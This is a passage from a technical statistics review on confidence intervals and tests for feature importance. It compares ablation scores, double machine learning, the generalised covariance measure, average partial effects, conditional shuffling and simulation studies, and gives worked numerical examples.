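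The standard error can increase far more with squared error. In the example with 2,000 rows and a noise variance of 1, using separate rows raises the standard error for an input with an importance of 0.01 from 0.0045 to 0.064, a factor of 14. This happens because the noise in the outcome, which pairing cancels, now dominates the comparison. For an input with an importance of 1, the factor is only 1.8. The method is therefore least efficient for weak inputs, the ones that need it. *Semi-knockoffs* also notes a substantial loss of power in practice.

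If the analyst tests many inputs with the same two halves, all the useless inputs get almost the same score, because each score compares nearly the same predictor on the same two sets of rows. If the half used to score the full model happens to be easier to predict, they may all look important. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) draws a new random split for each input. This makes the scores of useless inputs nearly uncorrelated, so they are much less likely to all look important at once.

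### Adding noise or widening the interval

Dai, Shen and Pan keep the paired comparison and add random noise with standard deviation c/√n to the score. They choose c by repeatedly permuting the data until the coverage looks right. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that this takes a lot of computation and that the noise seems unnecessary. Two analysts with the same data and models could also reach different conclusions.

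They propose widening the ordinary interval by c/√n at each end. Near zero importance, the estimator's variation shrinks faster than 1/√n, so in large samples the added width exceeds the estimation error. Coverage at zero then approaches 100% instead of 95%. For strong inputs, the normal approximation already works, and the added width makes the interval slightly conservative. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes the same kind of widening for conditional shuffling, with any constant c.

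Any positive constant works in theory, but in a finite sample its size determines which inputs the test can detect. Verdinelli and Wasserman set c to the standard deviation of the outcome and report that the method is insensitive to this choice. With 2,000 rows and a noise variance of 1, that standard deviation is at least 1, so each end of the interval moves outward by at least 0.022. This is five times the paired standard error for an input with an importance of 0.01. The result also depends on units, because changing the outcome from metres to centimetres multiplies the score by 10,000 but the added width by only 100. Scaling the outcome to variance one before the analysis avoids this.

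Verdinelli and Wasserman consider using separate rows, adding noise and widening the interval to be essentially the same fix, since all three make the uncertainty at zero proportional to 1/√n. In a simple parametric model, an efficient interval at zero would have a length proportional to 1/n. With 10,000 rows, these lengths are 0.01 and 0.0001, apart from constants. In 2023 they knew of no interval that had the shorter length at zero, the usual length elsewhere, and correct coverage for every value in between.

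They also describe the HulC, an interval introduced by Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman that needs no standard error. For 95% coverage, the analyst divides the data into six blocks, computes a score in each, and uses the lowest and highest scores as the endpoints. The interval misses the true value only when all six scores fall on the same side of it, which happens 3.1% of the time if each score is equally likely to be above or below. But with 2,000 rows, each block has only about 333, of which 267 train the models, and the analyst still has to widen the interval near zero.

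### Hudson's boundary method

Hudson (2023), in *Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures at the boundary*, achieves the faster rate at zero by changing the estimator. Hudson starts from the reduced model and searches for a correction, using the missing input, that would improve its predictions. For squared error, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the reduced model and compute its errors.
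2. Choose a large family of possible corrections, such as smooth functions of all the inputs.
3. Subtract from each correction the part that the other inputs can predict, and measure how closely the rest follows the reduced model's errors.
4. Use this to estimate the largest reduction in squared error that any correction in the family can achieve. This is the estimate of importance.
5. Multiply each row's contribution by +1 or −1 at random and recompute the largest reduction. Many repetitions show how large it would be for a useless input.

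The subtraction in step 3 removes the first-order effect of errors in the reduced model, which would otherwise make the estimate converge too slowly. As a result, a useless input's estimated importance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and step 5 gives a valid p-value in large samples. When the importance is positive, the estimate is as precise in large samples as the ordinary difference in performance.

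To build a confidence interval, Hudson simulates the estimation error under both zero and positive importance, then combines the two according to how strongly the data support each. The interval is symmetric around the estimate, except that its lower end cannot go below zero. The proof covers an importance of exactly zero and any fixed positive importance, but not importance that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, which is where the ordinary interval had its lowest coverage.

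The method also limits the complexity of the models, which rules out gradient-boosted trees, one of the most common choices for tabular data. Hudson suggests a cross-fitted version as future work. The method cannot detect an effect that resembles none of the corrections in its family. In Hudson's simulations, the intervals were narrower than those from separate rows but contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

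*The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) proposes a related test that uses a single correction instead of a family. The test multiplies the reduced model's errors by an estimated function of all the inputs, chosen to make the test powerful. If the input adds nothing to the conditional mean, the ideal version of this product averages zero but still varies from row to row, so the normal approximation works. The test gives a p-value for the null hypothesis of zero importance, but no interval for the size of the importance.

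Targeted learning addresses a different problem, bias in finite samples. Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, repeatedly adjust an estimate of the data's distribution until the average of its estimated influence function is close to zero. This is meant to leave less bias than a single correction. They developed the method for conditional shuffling, and state that it cannot be applied directly to methods that refit the model, because it needs one consistent description of the distribution. They simulated only a strong effect, with a coefficient of 5 and a noise variance of 1, so their results don't show how the method behaves when importance is near zero.

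### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Two papers from late 2025 handle zero importance without separate rows for the two models, but under conditions that limit their use for ordinary ablation. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) uses a randomisation test. If an input is unrelated to the outcome and independent of the other inputs, shuffling its column does not change the distribution of the data. The real score should then look like a typical shuffled score, and if it is higher than all of 99 shuffled scores, the p-value is 1/100. The test is valid for any sample size and needs no added noise. But it relies on independent inputs, so it does not solve the problem for the correlated features analysts usually have.

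*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) measures how much an input explains differences in people's responses to a treatment. It combines an ordinary interval with a separate test of zero importance. If the ordinary interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03 and the test does not reject zero, the analyst reports an interval from 0 to 0.03. The test provides coverage when the true importance is zero, and the ordinary interval provides it when the importance is positive. As with Hudson's method, this argument handles zero and positive importance separately and does not show whether coverage holds when the importance is positive but tiny relative to the sample size.

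*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) covers the values in between. It gives an interval for estimators that use separate training and test rows. In large samples, the interval has correct coverage even for the least favourable distribution at each sample size, and the variance can be zero. For each candidate value, the method uses an ordinary p-value if the data are clearly far from that value, and a conservative one otherwise. The simplest conservative choice is a p-value of 1, which keeps every candidate near the estimate in the interval, much like widening it. The interval covers a value that depends on the fitted models, so its guarantee is closer to that of Lei and colleagues than to one about population importance.

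A useless input tends to have a slightly negative score, so the test rejects less often than it should. *MATCH* addresses this bias by subtracting an estimate of it when the estimate is positive. It still requires separate rows for fitting and testing.

### Testing against a threshold

Zero is often the wrong value to test. With enough data, a test will reject zero for an input that improves accuracy by 0.0001, a gain too small to justify collecting the input. Williamson and colleagues therefore also propose testing whether importance exceeds a threshold β chosen in advance, for example one percentage point of accuracy. The test subtracts β from the estimated importance and divides by the standard error. At the 5% level, the analyst concludes that the importance is above β if the result exceeds 1.645.

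Requiring separate rows for the full and reduced models seems too cautious when the threshold β is fixed and positive. The reason given is that the hypothesis of an importance between zero and β includes zero. But if the true importance is zero and the fitted models approach the ideal ones, the paired score converges to zero, which is below β, so the probability of a false positive tends to zero even though the score is not normally distributed. If the true importance equals β, the influence function does not vanish and the paired standard error is valid under the usual conditions.

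Scoring both models on the same rows, rather than on separate ones, can change the outcome of a test. Suppose that removing a feature lowers accuracy from 0.85 to 0.82 on 2,000 rows, exactly one of the two models is right on 9% of them, and the threshold for the loss is 0.01. The paired standard error is 0.0067, so the loss of 0.03 is 3.0 standard errors above the threshold. If each model is scored on a separate half of the rows, the standard error is 0.0166 and the same loss is only 1.2 standard errors above the threshold.

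The threshold must be large compared with the error from fitting. In the double-descent example, with 40 training rows and 50 inputs, an irrelevant input had an expected score of +0.54. With enough evaluation rows, a test against a threshold of 0.1 would usually classify that input as important.

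## Estimating a partial effect instead of a loss in performance

The problems near zero arise because population importance is a squared quantity. An analyst can avoid the square by estimating the partial effect itself. Econometricians have developed ways to do this with flexible machine-learning models and still get ordinary confidence intervals.

### The partially linear model

The simplest approach assumes that the input of interest has a constant linear effect, while the other inputs can affect the outcome in any way:

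Y = βXⱼ + h(X₋ⱼ) + ε

Here X₋ⱼ stands for all the inputs except j, h is an unknown function, and ε is noise that averages zero whatever values the inputs take. Robinson studied this partially linear model in 1988. If Y is an essay's grade and Xⱼ is its length, then under the model every extra hundred words changes the expected grade by the same amount, but topic and tone can interact with each other in any way.

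The unknown function is easy to remove. Averaging both sides over cases that share the same X₋ⱼ gives μ₋ⱼ = βνⱼ + h(X₋ⱼ), where νⱼ is again the best prediction of Xⱼ from the other inputs. Subtracting this from the first equation leaves

Y − μ₋ⱼ = β(Xⱼ − νⱼ) + ε

The part of the outcome that the other inputs cannot predict is therefore linear in the part of Xⱼ that they cannot predict, with slope β.

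### Residual-on-residual regression

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, built a general method on this idea. They called it double machine learning because it needs two predictions. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, set out the algorithm, which for this model works as follows:

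1. Divide the rows at random into K folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to fit one model that predicts the outcome from X₋ⱼ and another that predicts Xⱼ from X₋ⱼ.
3. On the fold left out, subtract each prediction from the actual value. This gives an outcome residual ûᵢ and an input residual v̂ᵢ for every row.
4. Pool the residuals and regress one on the other. The estimate is β̂ = Σv̂ᵢûᵢ / Σv̂ᵢ².
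5. Compute the standard error, √(Σv̂ᵢ²(ûᵢ − β̂v̂ᵢ)²) / Σv̂ᵢ². The 95% interval is β̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The first model in step 2 is the reduced model from an ablation, so an analyst who has already run a cross-fitted ablation on 20 inputs with five folds needs only 100 more fits to estimate all 20 partial effects.

In the earlier example, the outcome was 2A + C + noise, and B had a correlation of 0.95 with A but no effect. The best prediction of A from B and C is 0.95B, and the best prediction of the outcome from them is 1.9B + C. The outcome residual is therefore 2(A − 0.95B) + noise, and regressing it on A − 0.95B gives a slope of 2. The same procedure gives slopes of 0 for B and 1 for C. With ideal predictions and 2,000 rows, the 95% intervals are ±0.14 for A and B and ±0.04 for C. The slopes rank the inputs correctly, and the interval for B is valid even though its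 effect is exactly zero.

### Why small errors in the models matter less

Write a for the error in the predicted outcome and b for the error in the predicted input, so that the residuals become û = β(Xⱼ − νⱼ) + ε + a and v̂ = Xⱼ − νⱼ + b. With many evaluation rows, the estimate is approximately

β̂ ≈ β + E[b(a − βb)] / (unique variation + E[b²])

Terms with a single factor of a or b average zero, because these errors depend only on the other inputs, while Xⱼ − νⱼ and ε average zero at every value of those inputs. This leaves the error in predicting the input multiplied by a − βb, which is the error in the implied estimate of h. Econometricians call this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality.

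A simpler approach is to estimate h with a flexible model, subtract it from the outcome, and regress the result on Xⱼ itself. Its bias is proportional to the error in h. Suppose β is 0.5, the unique variation is 1, and the predictable part of the input also has variance 1. If every prediction has a typical error of 0.1, the simpler estimate can be off by up to 0.05 and the residual-on-residual estimate by up to 0.015. Reducing the errors to 0.01 lowers these limits to 0.005 and 0.00015. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, the simpler estimate was badly biased with random forests, even though h was a smooth function of a few variables. The residual-on-residual estimate was centred on the true effect.

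The interval is valid only if the product of errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the same rate that intervals for population importance require. If the analyst assigned the input at random and so knows νⱼ exactly, b is zero and even a poor model of the outcome causes no bias. If νⱼ is estimated with error, even a perfect model of the outcome still leaves a bias of −βb² in the numerator.

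Ahrens and colleagues warn that standard learners with default settings may not reach the required rate. They also found that equally reasonable choices of learner can lead to different conclusions. Step 3 at least provides a check, since the residuals show how well each model predicts new rows.

Cross-fitting is needed because a model can overfit its training rows, which makes their residuals too small. Suppose overfitting shrinks every residual by 20% in the outcome model and by 50% in the input model. A final regression on the same rows would then give an estimate 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times the true effect. Ahrens and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a related setting, using boosted trees to predict an input from 200 variables before the final regression. Without cross-fitting, the average bias was 0.37 and none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value of zero. Cross-fitting reduced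 the average bias to −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

A neural network can replace the whole procedure in some cases. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on simulated data sets with known effects. The network returns an estimate and an interval for a new data set in about 0.02 seconds, without fitting more models. In the paper's experiments, which included partially linear regression, it generally had the lowest error of the methods compared, and its intervals had close to the intended coverage. Its guarantee covers most data sets from a population of problems similar to those in training. A guarantee for one particular problem would require far more training data.

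### The link to the ablation score

The formula for a linear outcome still holds in the partially linear model, where the other inputs can have any effect:

population importance = β² × unique variation

The ablation score therefore loses the sign of β and shrinks quadratically as β approaches zero. If a feature's unique variation is 1, effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 have population importance of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025.

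The standard error of β̂ does not shrink in this way. With 2,000 rows, a noise variance of 1 and ideal predictions, it is 0.022 whether the effect is 0.2 or zero. An effect of 0.1 is therefore 4.5 standard errors from zero. The corresponding ablation score is 0.01 with a paired standard error of 0.0045, so it is only 2.2 standard errors from zero.

The interval for β also gives an interval for β², which is normalised LOCO. If the interval for β runs from −0.02 to 0.05, the interval for β² runs from 0 to 0.0025. It covers β² at least as often as the original interval covers β, including when β² is zero or just above it, and near zero its length is proportional to 1/n. Converting it to population importance requires multiplying by the unique variation, which is also an estimate. All of this depends on the partially linear model being correct.

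### Negative scores and standard errors

The connection is exact for least squares with normal inputs. There, removing an input improves predictions on average when its population importance is below s²/(n − p − 1), where s² is the noise variance, n the number of training rows and p the number of inputs. Replacing population importance with β² times the unique variation and dividing by the unique variation gives

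β² < s² / [(n − p − 1) × unique variation]

The right-hand side is the expected sampling variance of the fitted coefficient. The expected ablation score is therefore negative exactly when the true coefficient is smaller in absolute value than the standard error of its estimate, taken as the square root of that expected variance. This holds no matter how strongly the inputs are correlated.

For example, with 100 rows, 20 independent inputs and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is 0.113. An input with a coefficient of 0.1 has an expected score of −0.003, while its fitted coefficient averages the correct 0.1. In a single sample, though, the fitted coefficient has the wrong sign about 19% of the time. A true coefficient equal to its standard error would be statistically significant at the 5% level in only about 17% of samples. An ordinary regression would therefore also usually fail to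 detect inputs with negative expected scores, but it provides a standard error for each coefficient.

### Testing for zero with the generalised covariance measure

An analyst who only wants to know whether an input matters can use the products of the two residuals, Rᵢ = v̂ᵢûᵢ, without estimating β. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, divide the average product by its standard error:

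T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the outcome is conditionally independent of the input given the others, T is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Unlike the row-by-row differences in an ablation, the products still vary when the input is useless, because each is the input's residual times noise. The test therefore needs no added noise, widened interval or separate rows.

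The bias under the null hypothesis is the average of ab, so it vanishes if either model is accurate. Shah and Peters recommend fitting and testing on the same rows here, because prediction errors are usually smaller on the training data and the proof under the null hypothesis doesn't require separate rows. Estimating the size of a non-zero effect, however, generally requires separate rows or extra conditions on the models.

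Using the standard deviation of the products also handles noise whose size depends on the other inputs. In one of their examples, the input and the outcome each equal a shared variable Z times independent noise, where Z and both noise terms are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The residuals are uncorrelated, but their products have variance 3. An ordinary correlation test would assume a variance of 1, so its false positive rate would be about 26% instead of 5%.

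Shah and Peters also prove that no test of conditional independence can work for every distribution. If the other inputs are continuous, any test that limits false positives to 5% under every conditionally independent distribution detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. To prove this, they hide a rounded copy of the input in the distant digits of another input. The original input then adds almost nothing, but a finite sample looks nearly the same as before. A test therefore needs some assumption, and Shah and Peters assume that the two regressions predict well enough. The impossibility also applies to ablation when an analyst uses it to test conditional independence.

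### How much more efficient the residual methods are

Zheng and Raskutti, in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compare the generalised covariance measure with the ablation score by dividing each one's standard deviation by its mean. For a linear outcome with noise variance s², write v for Xⱼ − νⱼ. The squares of these ratios, multiplied by the number of rows, are

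covariance measure: [Var(v²) + s²E(v²)/β²] / E(v²)²

ablation score: [Var(v²) + 4s²E(v²)/β²] / E(v²)²

Relative to the signal, noise adds four times as much variance to the ablation score as to the covariance measure. Each row contributes βv² + vε to the covariance measure and β²v² + 2βvε to the ablation score, and the factor of 2 becomes 4 in the variance. The covariance measure is therefore more efficient for any linear outcome, and its advantage grows as the effect gets weaker.

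With two normal inputs, and with the input variances, the noise variance and the coefficient all equal to 1, the ratio of the two expressions is

[4 + 2(1 − ρ²)] / [1 + 2(1 − ρ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. It is 2 when they are uncorrelated and about 3.2 when ρ is 0.9. The table translates this into the number of rows needed for a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. It also includes the residual-on-residual coefficient, which does better still because dividing by the squared input residuals removes the Var(v²) term.

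| Correlation | Ablation score | Covariance measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 733 | 333 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 2,305 | 726 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 20,300 | 5,225 | 5,025 |

Part of this advantage comes from the choice of scale. Squaring an effect roughly doubles a small percentage error in it. Taking the square root of the ablation score reverses this and cuts the number of rows needed by three quarters, to 150 at zero correlation and 576 at 0.9, which is fewer than the covariance measure needs. The squared loss can also be as informative as the effect itself. In ordinary least squares, the F-test for dropping one input uses the increase in squared error on the training rows and gives the same p-value as the t-test on the coefficient. The more practical advantage of the residual methods is that their normal approximation still works when the effect is zero.

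The ablation score can be more efficient than the covariance measure when effects are non-linear. Zheng and Raskutti prove that, for a sum of separate effects, the covariance measure is more efficient only if the input's residual is correlated strongly enough with the unpredictable part of its effect. Suppose the outcome is 0.5X + X² + noise, where X and the noise are independent standard normal variables. To reach 10% precision, the covariance measure needs 4,600 rows and the ablation score about 1,560, because most of the effect comes from the squared term.

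### Average partial effects

If an input's effect varies, an analyst can estimate its average. Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning*, define the average partial effect as the slope of the conditional mean with respect to the input, averaged over the population. In the partially linear model, this average equals β.

Averaging the slopes of a fitted model is not reliable, because a model can predict well and still have the wrong slopes. A random forest is an extreme case. Its predictions are flat between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Klyne and Shah therefore correct each row's slope using its prediction error:

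estimate = average of [slope of f̂ − ρ̂ × (Y − f̂)]

Here f̂ is the full model's prediction, and ρ̂ estimates the score function, which is the derivative of the log density of Xⱼ given the other inputs. If Xⱼ given the other inputs is normal with mean νⱼ and variance τ², then −ρ is (Xⱼ − νⱼ)/τ². If the true slope is 2 and the fitted slope is 1.5, the model predicts too little when Xⱼ is unexpectedly high and too much when it is unexpectedly low, and the correction adds the missing 0.5.

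The bias of the estimate is the average product of the error in f̂ and the error in ρ̂, so it is zero if either is exact, a property called double robustness. With cross-fitting, the standard deviation of the row contributions gives an ordinary confidence interval.

Klyne and Shah make two further changes so that the method works with decision trees. They smooth the fitted model by averaging its predictions over nearby values of the input, using the widest smoothing that does not noticeably increase the cross-validated error. They also assume that the other inputs affect only the centre and spread of this input's distribution, not its shape, which reduces estimating ρ to two regressions and a one-dimensional problem.

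The input must be continuous, and its density must fall to zero at the ends of its range. For an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, no estimator can achieve an error proportional to 1/√n without further assumptions. For a yes-or-no input, the analogous quantity is the average difference between the predictions for "yes" and "no".

### When a single slope misleads

*Residualised Treatment Intensity and the Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (Schäper, 2025) shows when the simpler residual-on-residual slope equals the average partial effect in a non-linear relationship. The two are always equal if the input's residual is normally distributed and independent of the other inputs. If the outcome is at most quadratic in the input, the residual only has to be independent of the other inputs and have a third moment of zero, as any symmetric distribution with a finite third moment does. If the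 outcome is cubic, the residual must also have the same kurtosis as a normal distribution.

If an input is skewed, the regression slope can be far from the average partial effect. Suppose X is the only input and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the outcome is X² plus noise. The average partial effect is 2, but the regression slope is 4, because the rare large values of X strongly influence the regression and the curve is steepest there.

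Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Lal and Chou (2025) simulate an outcome that rises with the logarithm of a skewed count in *Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*. The average partial effect is 0.365, but the slope converges to 0.247. With a million rows, the slope's 95% interval runs from 0.247 to 0.249, so more data narrows the interval without correcting the bias.

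When an input's effect varies between groups, the regression gives more weight to groups in which the other inputs predict that input poorly, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose an input has an effect of 1 in half of all cases, where its unique variation is 0.1, and no effect in the other half, where its unique variation is 1.9. Its average partial effect is 0.5 but its slope is 0.05, so ranking by slope would place it below an input with a constant effect of 0.2. Verdinelli and Wasserman allow for such differences with a model in which β is a function of the other inputs.

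Even a correctly estimated average partial effect can miss a strong effect. If an input raises the outcome by one unit in half of cases and lowers it by one unit in the other half, the average partial effect is zero. The same happens when the outcome is the square of an input that is symmetric around zero. The slope and the generalised covariance measure are then also zero, although the population importance is 2 for a standard normal input. The ablation score can detect both effects if the fitted models are flexible enough. An analyst could also add transformed versions of the input, such as its square, to the covariance test.

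### Little unique variation

With constant noise variance and ideal predictions, the standard error of the coefficient is s/√(n × unique variation). A correlation of 0.95 with one other input makes the standard error 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation, so the analyst needs about ten times as many rows for the same precision.

The wide interval is still more informative than a low ablation score. In the earlier example with 100 rows and 20 inputs, an input with a coefficient of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.95 with another input had an expected score of −0.005. The interval for its coefficient would typically run from about −0.4 to 1.0. Because this interval includes zero as well as large positive values, a reader can see that there is too little information to tell whether the input has an effect. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that the input is useless.

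Ranking inputs by their estimated coefficients is risky for the same reason. The estimated coefficient of a useless input with that much correlation has about a 40% chance of exceeding 0.3 in absolute value. An analyst should therefore report the intervals along with the ranking.

### What a causal interpretation requires

A partial effect compares different cases, so it equals the effect of changing the input only if nothing outside the list of inputs influences both that input and the outcome. Klyne and Shah express this condition as follows: among cases with the same other inputs, the input's value is unrelated to the outcomes those cases would have at each possible value of the input. Under this condition, the average partial effect is the average change in the outcome, per unit increase in the input, if every case's input rose by a very small amount.

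The partial effect also depends on which other inputs are held fixed. If a more formal tone makes an essay longer and length raises the grade, holding length fixed leaves out the part of tone's effect that works through length. An analyst who repeats the procedure for every feature in a list holds a different set of features fixed each time, and some of them may be consequences of the feature under study. Debiasing removes errors that arise in fitting the models, but it cannot correct either problem.

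### A loss-based score with less bias

Conditional shuffling measures a loss in performance, but it shares some of the advantages of the residual methods. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* studies a version that replaces each value of an input with a prediction from the other inputs plus a residual from another row. The replacement values are realistic if the residuals are independent of the other inputs.

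The paper proves that a useless input's score converges to zero if either the full model learns to ignore the input or the distribution of the replacement values approaches the right one. This is a form of double robustness. By contrast, an ablation score converges to zero only if the excess errors of two separately fitted models cancel.

For a useless input in a linear model with normal inputs, the bias of conditional shuffling is of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for ablation. The bias is smaller because an error in the replacement value changes the prediction by that error times the input's fitted coefficient, which is close to zero. In the example with 100 training rows and 20 independent inputs, ablation gave a useless input an expected score of −0.016. Conditional shuffling gives about +0.003 after halving, if the analyst fits the input model on a separate set of 100 rows. With 1,000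 rows in each set, the expected scores are −0.001 for ablation and +0.00002 for conditional shuffling.

The halving is needed because conditional shuffling converges to twice the population importance. The paper generalises this correction with Sobol-CPI, which draws several replacement values for each row and averages the full model's predictions before computing the loss. With k draws, the result converges to (1 + 1/k) times the population importance, so dividing by this factor corrects it. Averaging over many draws approximates the reduced model's prediction without fitting that model. A single draw is better for identifying useless inputs, but many draws estimate population importance more precisely.

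Sobol-CPI estimates the same population quantity as the ablation score, so it also loses the sign of the effect and gives low scores to correlated inputs. Its influence function is also zero when the true importance is zero, so an ordinary confidence interval fails there too. For testing, the paper suggests a Wilcoxon test that compares each row's loss before and after the replacement. The test's false positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of the input given the others.

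## Simulations in which the true importance is known

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that generates the data, so they know which inputs matter and can often calculate each input's exact population importance. They can then draw repeated samples to estimate an interval's coverage and a test's false positive rate and power. The false positive rate is the share of useless inputs the test reports as important, which should be 5% at the 5% level, and power is the share of relevant inputs it detects. Some studies also report AUC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen relevant input above a randomly chosen useless one.

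*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) has the broadest comparison, covering nine methods. The table compares its design with five others.

| Study | Rows | Inputs | Correlation between inputs | Main models | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson and colleagues | 100–4,000 | 2 or 4 | None | Probit regression, additive model, random forest, weighted combination | 1,000 |
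| Verdinelli and Wasserman | 1,000 | 5 or 10 | Varied | Linear regression plus random forest | 100 |
| Zheng and Raskutti | 1,000 | 20 | Up to 0.9 for one pair | Boosted trees, neural network, support vector machine | 50 or 100 |
| Chamma and colleagues | 100–1,000 | 50 or 100 | 0 to 0.8 within blocks | Neural network, random forest | 100 |
| *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* | Varied | 50 or 100 | 0.6 between neighbours | Weighted combination of learners | At least 50 |
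| *Semi-knockoffs* | 300 | 50 | 0.6 between neighbours | Boosted trees, neural network | 50 |

### Coverage with strong, independent inputs

Williamson and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" with probability Φ(2.5X₁ + 3.5X₂), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. An ideal classifier is right 92.7% of the time with both inputs, 79.1% without X₁ and 69.2% without X₂. The population importance is therefore 0.136 for X₁ and 0.236 for X₂.

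The simulations compared five-fold cross-fitting with fitting and evaluating on the same rows. With cross-fitting, the coverage of the 95% intervals rose to 95% for every model as the sample grew. Without it, coverage still reached 95% for the probit regression and the additive model, but not for the random forest or the weighted combination. Computing the standard error without cross-fitting also lowered coverage, even when the score was cross-fitted.

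The simulations included two useless inputs to measure false positives. The false positive rate stayed at the intended 5% with cross-fitting and was higher without it. Every test of a useless input evaluated the full and reduced models on separate rows, so these simulations do not show how a paired test would have performed.

Power was high at every sample size because the effects were large. With ideal classifiers and only 100 rows, the importance of X₂ is 3.1 standard errors from zero. If removing an input lowered accuracy by one percentage point, its importance would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero even with 4,000 rows, and the test would detect it about a third of the time.

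In further simulations with more inputs, including many useless inputs increased the bias of the importance estimates for relevant ones and reduced coverage in small samples. Both problems shrank as the sample grew, and the pattern was similar whether or not the useless inputs were correlated. Williamson and colleagues concluded that correlation makes population importance harder to interpret but not harder to estimate.

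### False positives with correlated inputs

Correlation causes false positives when the analyst shuffles an input instead of refitting the model without it. Chamma and colleagues generated 300 rows with 100 inputs in ten blocks of ten, and varied the correlation within each block from 0 to 0.8. The outcome depended on one input from each of five blocks. They fitted a neural network, then compared ordinary with conditional shuffling. Both ranked the inputs almost equally well, but as correlation increased, the false positive rate rose above the 5% target with ordinary shuffling and stayed at the target with conditional shuffling.

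Their analysis of a linear model explains the difference. Suppose X₁ has the coefficient w₁, X₂ is useless, both have variance one, and their correlation is ρ. With fitted coefficients ŵ₁ and ŵ₂, shuffling X₂ raises the mean squared error on unlimited test rows by

2ρŵ₂(w₁ − ŵ₁)

This is not zero for a fixed training sample, so a test with enough test rows will detect it, and its average across training samples is not zero either. When two inputs are positively correlated, least squares tends to overestimate one coefficient when it underestimates the other, so ŵ₂ and w₁ − ŵ₁ usually have the same sign. Shuffling therefore tends to make a useless correlated input look important, while ablation tends to make it look slightly harmful. With 300 training rows, a correlation of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, the useless input's average score under shuffling is about +0.012 and its expected ablation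 score is −0.003.

The nine-method comparison fits this pattern. It used 1,000 rows and 50 inputs, 20 of them relevant, with a correlation of 0.8 within blocks. Chamma and colleagues generated the outcome in five ways: yes-or-no, linear, linear with negative values set to zero, products of inputs only, and linear terms plus products. Ablation with a random forest controlled false positives but had poor power. Lazy training, the shortcut that approximates refitting a neural network, ranked inputs almost as well as the best methods, but it had an unreliable false positive rate and poor power.

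Later studies disagree with Williamson and colleagues about the test that evaluates the two models on separate rows. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* simulated a linear outcome with 100 inputs, a quarter of them relevant. The correlation was 0.6 between neighbouring inputs, 0.36 between inputs two places apart, and so on. The separate-rows test had a false positive rate above 5% unless the sample was large, while every other procedure compared stayed at or below 5%. *Semi-knockoffs* also reported too many false positives from this test, using boosted trees with 300 rows and 50 inputs.

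The most likely explanation is that the sample was small relative to the number of inputs, since the guarantee holds only in large samples and the original simulation had at most four inputs. The implementation may also differ. *Semi-knockoffs* describes the method as refitting on an independent data set, whereas in the original algorithm the evaluation rows are separate but the two models can share most of their training rows. If the models train on entirely different rows, one may predict better by chance, and a standard error based only on the test rows doesn't account for that.

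### Why the corrected tests detect so little

Widening the interval avoids these false positives, but in the simulations of *Semi-knockoffs* it left the ablation score with very little power. The paper's linear design shows why. The first 12 or so of the 50 inputs have coefficients between 1 and 2, and the noise variance is 1. Because the relevant inputs are neighbours and positively correlated, their contributions reinforce each other, and the outcome has a variance of about 93. A typical relevant input has a coefficient of 1.5 but a unique variation of only 0.47, so its population importance is about 1.06.

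Suppose all 300 rows are available for testing and the analyst widens the interval, as Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend, by the outcome's standard deviation divided by √300, which is 0.56. The boosted trees had an R² of 0.886 on held-out data, which implies a mean squared error of about 10.6, ten times the noise variance. With errors that large, the paired standard error is about 0.4. A score must then exceed roughly 1.2 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the test would miss a typical relevant input more than half the time. A more accurate model would reduce the standard error but not the widening.

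A second design in *Semi-knockoffs* makes the relevant input harder to find. The outcome equals that input plus noise with variance 0.25, and a useless input is a noisy copy of the relevant one, with a correlation of 0.89. The relevant input's population importance is about 0.18. The neural network had an R² of 0.567 on held-out data, compared with 0.8 for an ideal predictor, so its excess error was about 0.29, which is larger than that importance. The corrected ablation tests again had little power, as did the distilled conditional randomisation test, which first predicts the outcome from the other inputs and then tests whether the input explains what remains.

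The method *Semi-knockoffs* is named after was the most powerful in this design. For each input, it creates two replacement columns, one predicted from the other inputs and one predicted from the other inputs and the outcome, and adds shuffled residuals to each. If the input is useless, the outcome does not help predict it, so both columns have the same distribution and neither should give systematically lower losses. A Wilcoxon test compares the losses row by row. The model does not need separate test rows, which matters most in small samples. Repeating the shuffle five times increased power further.

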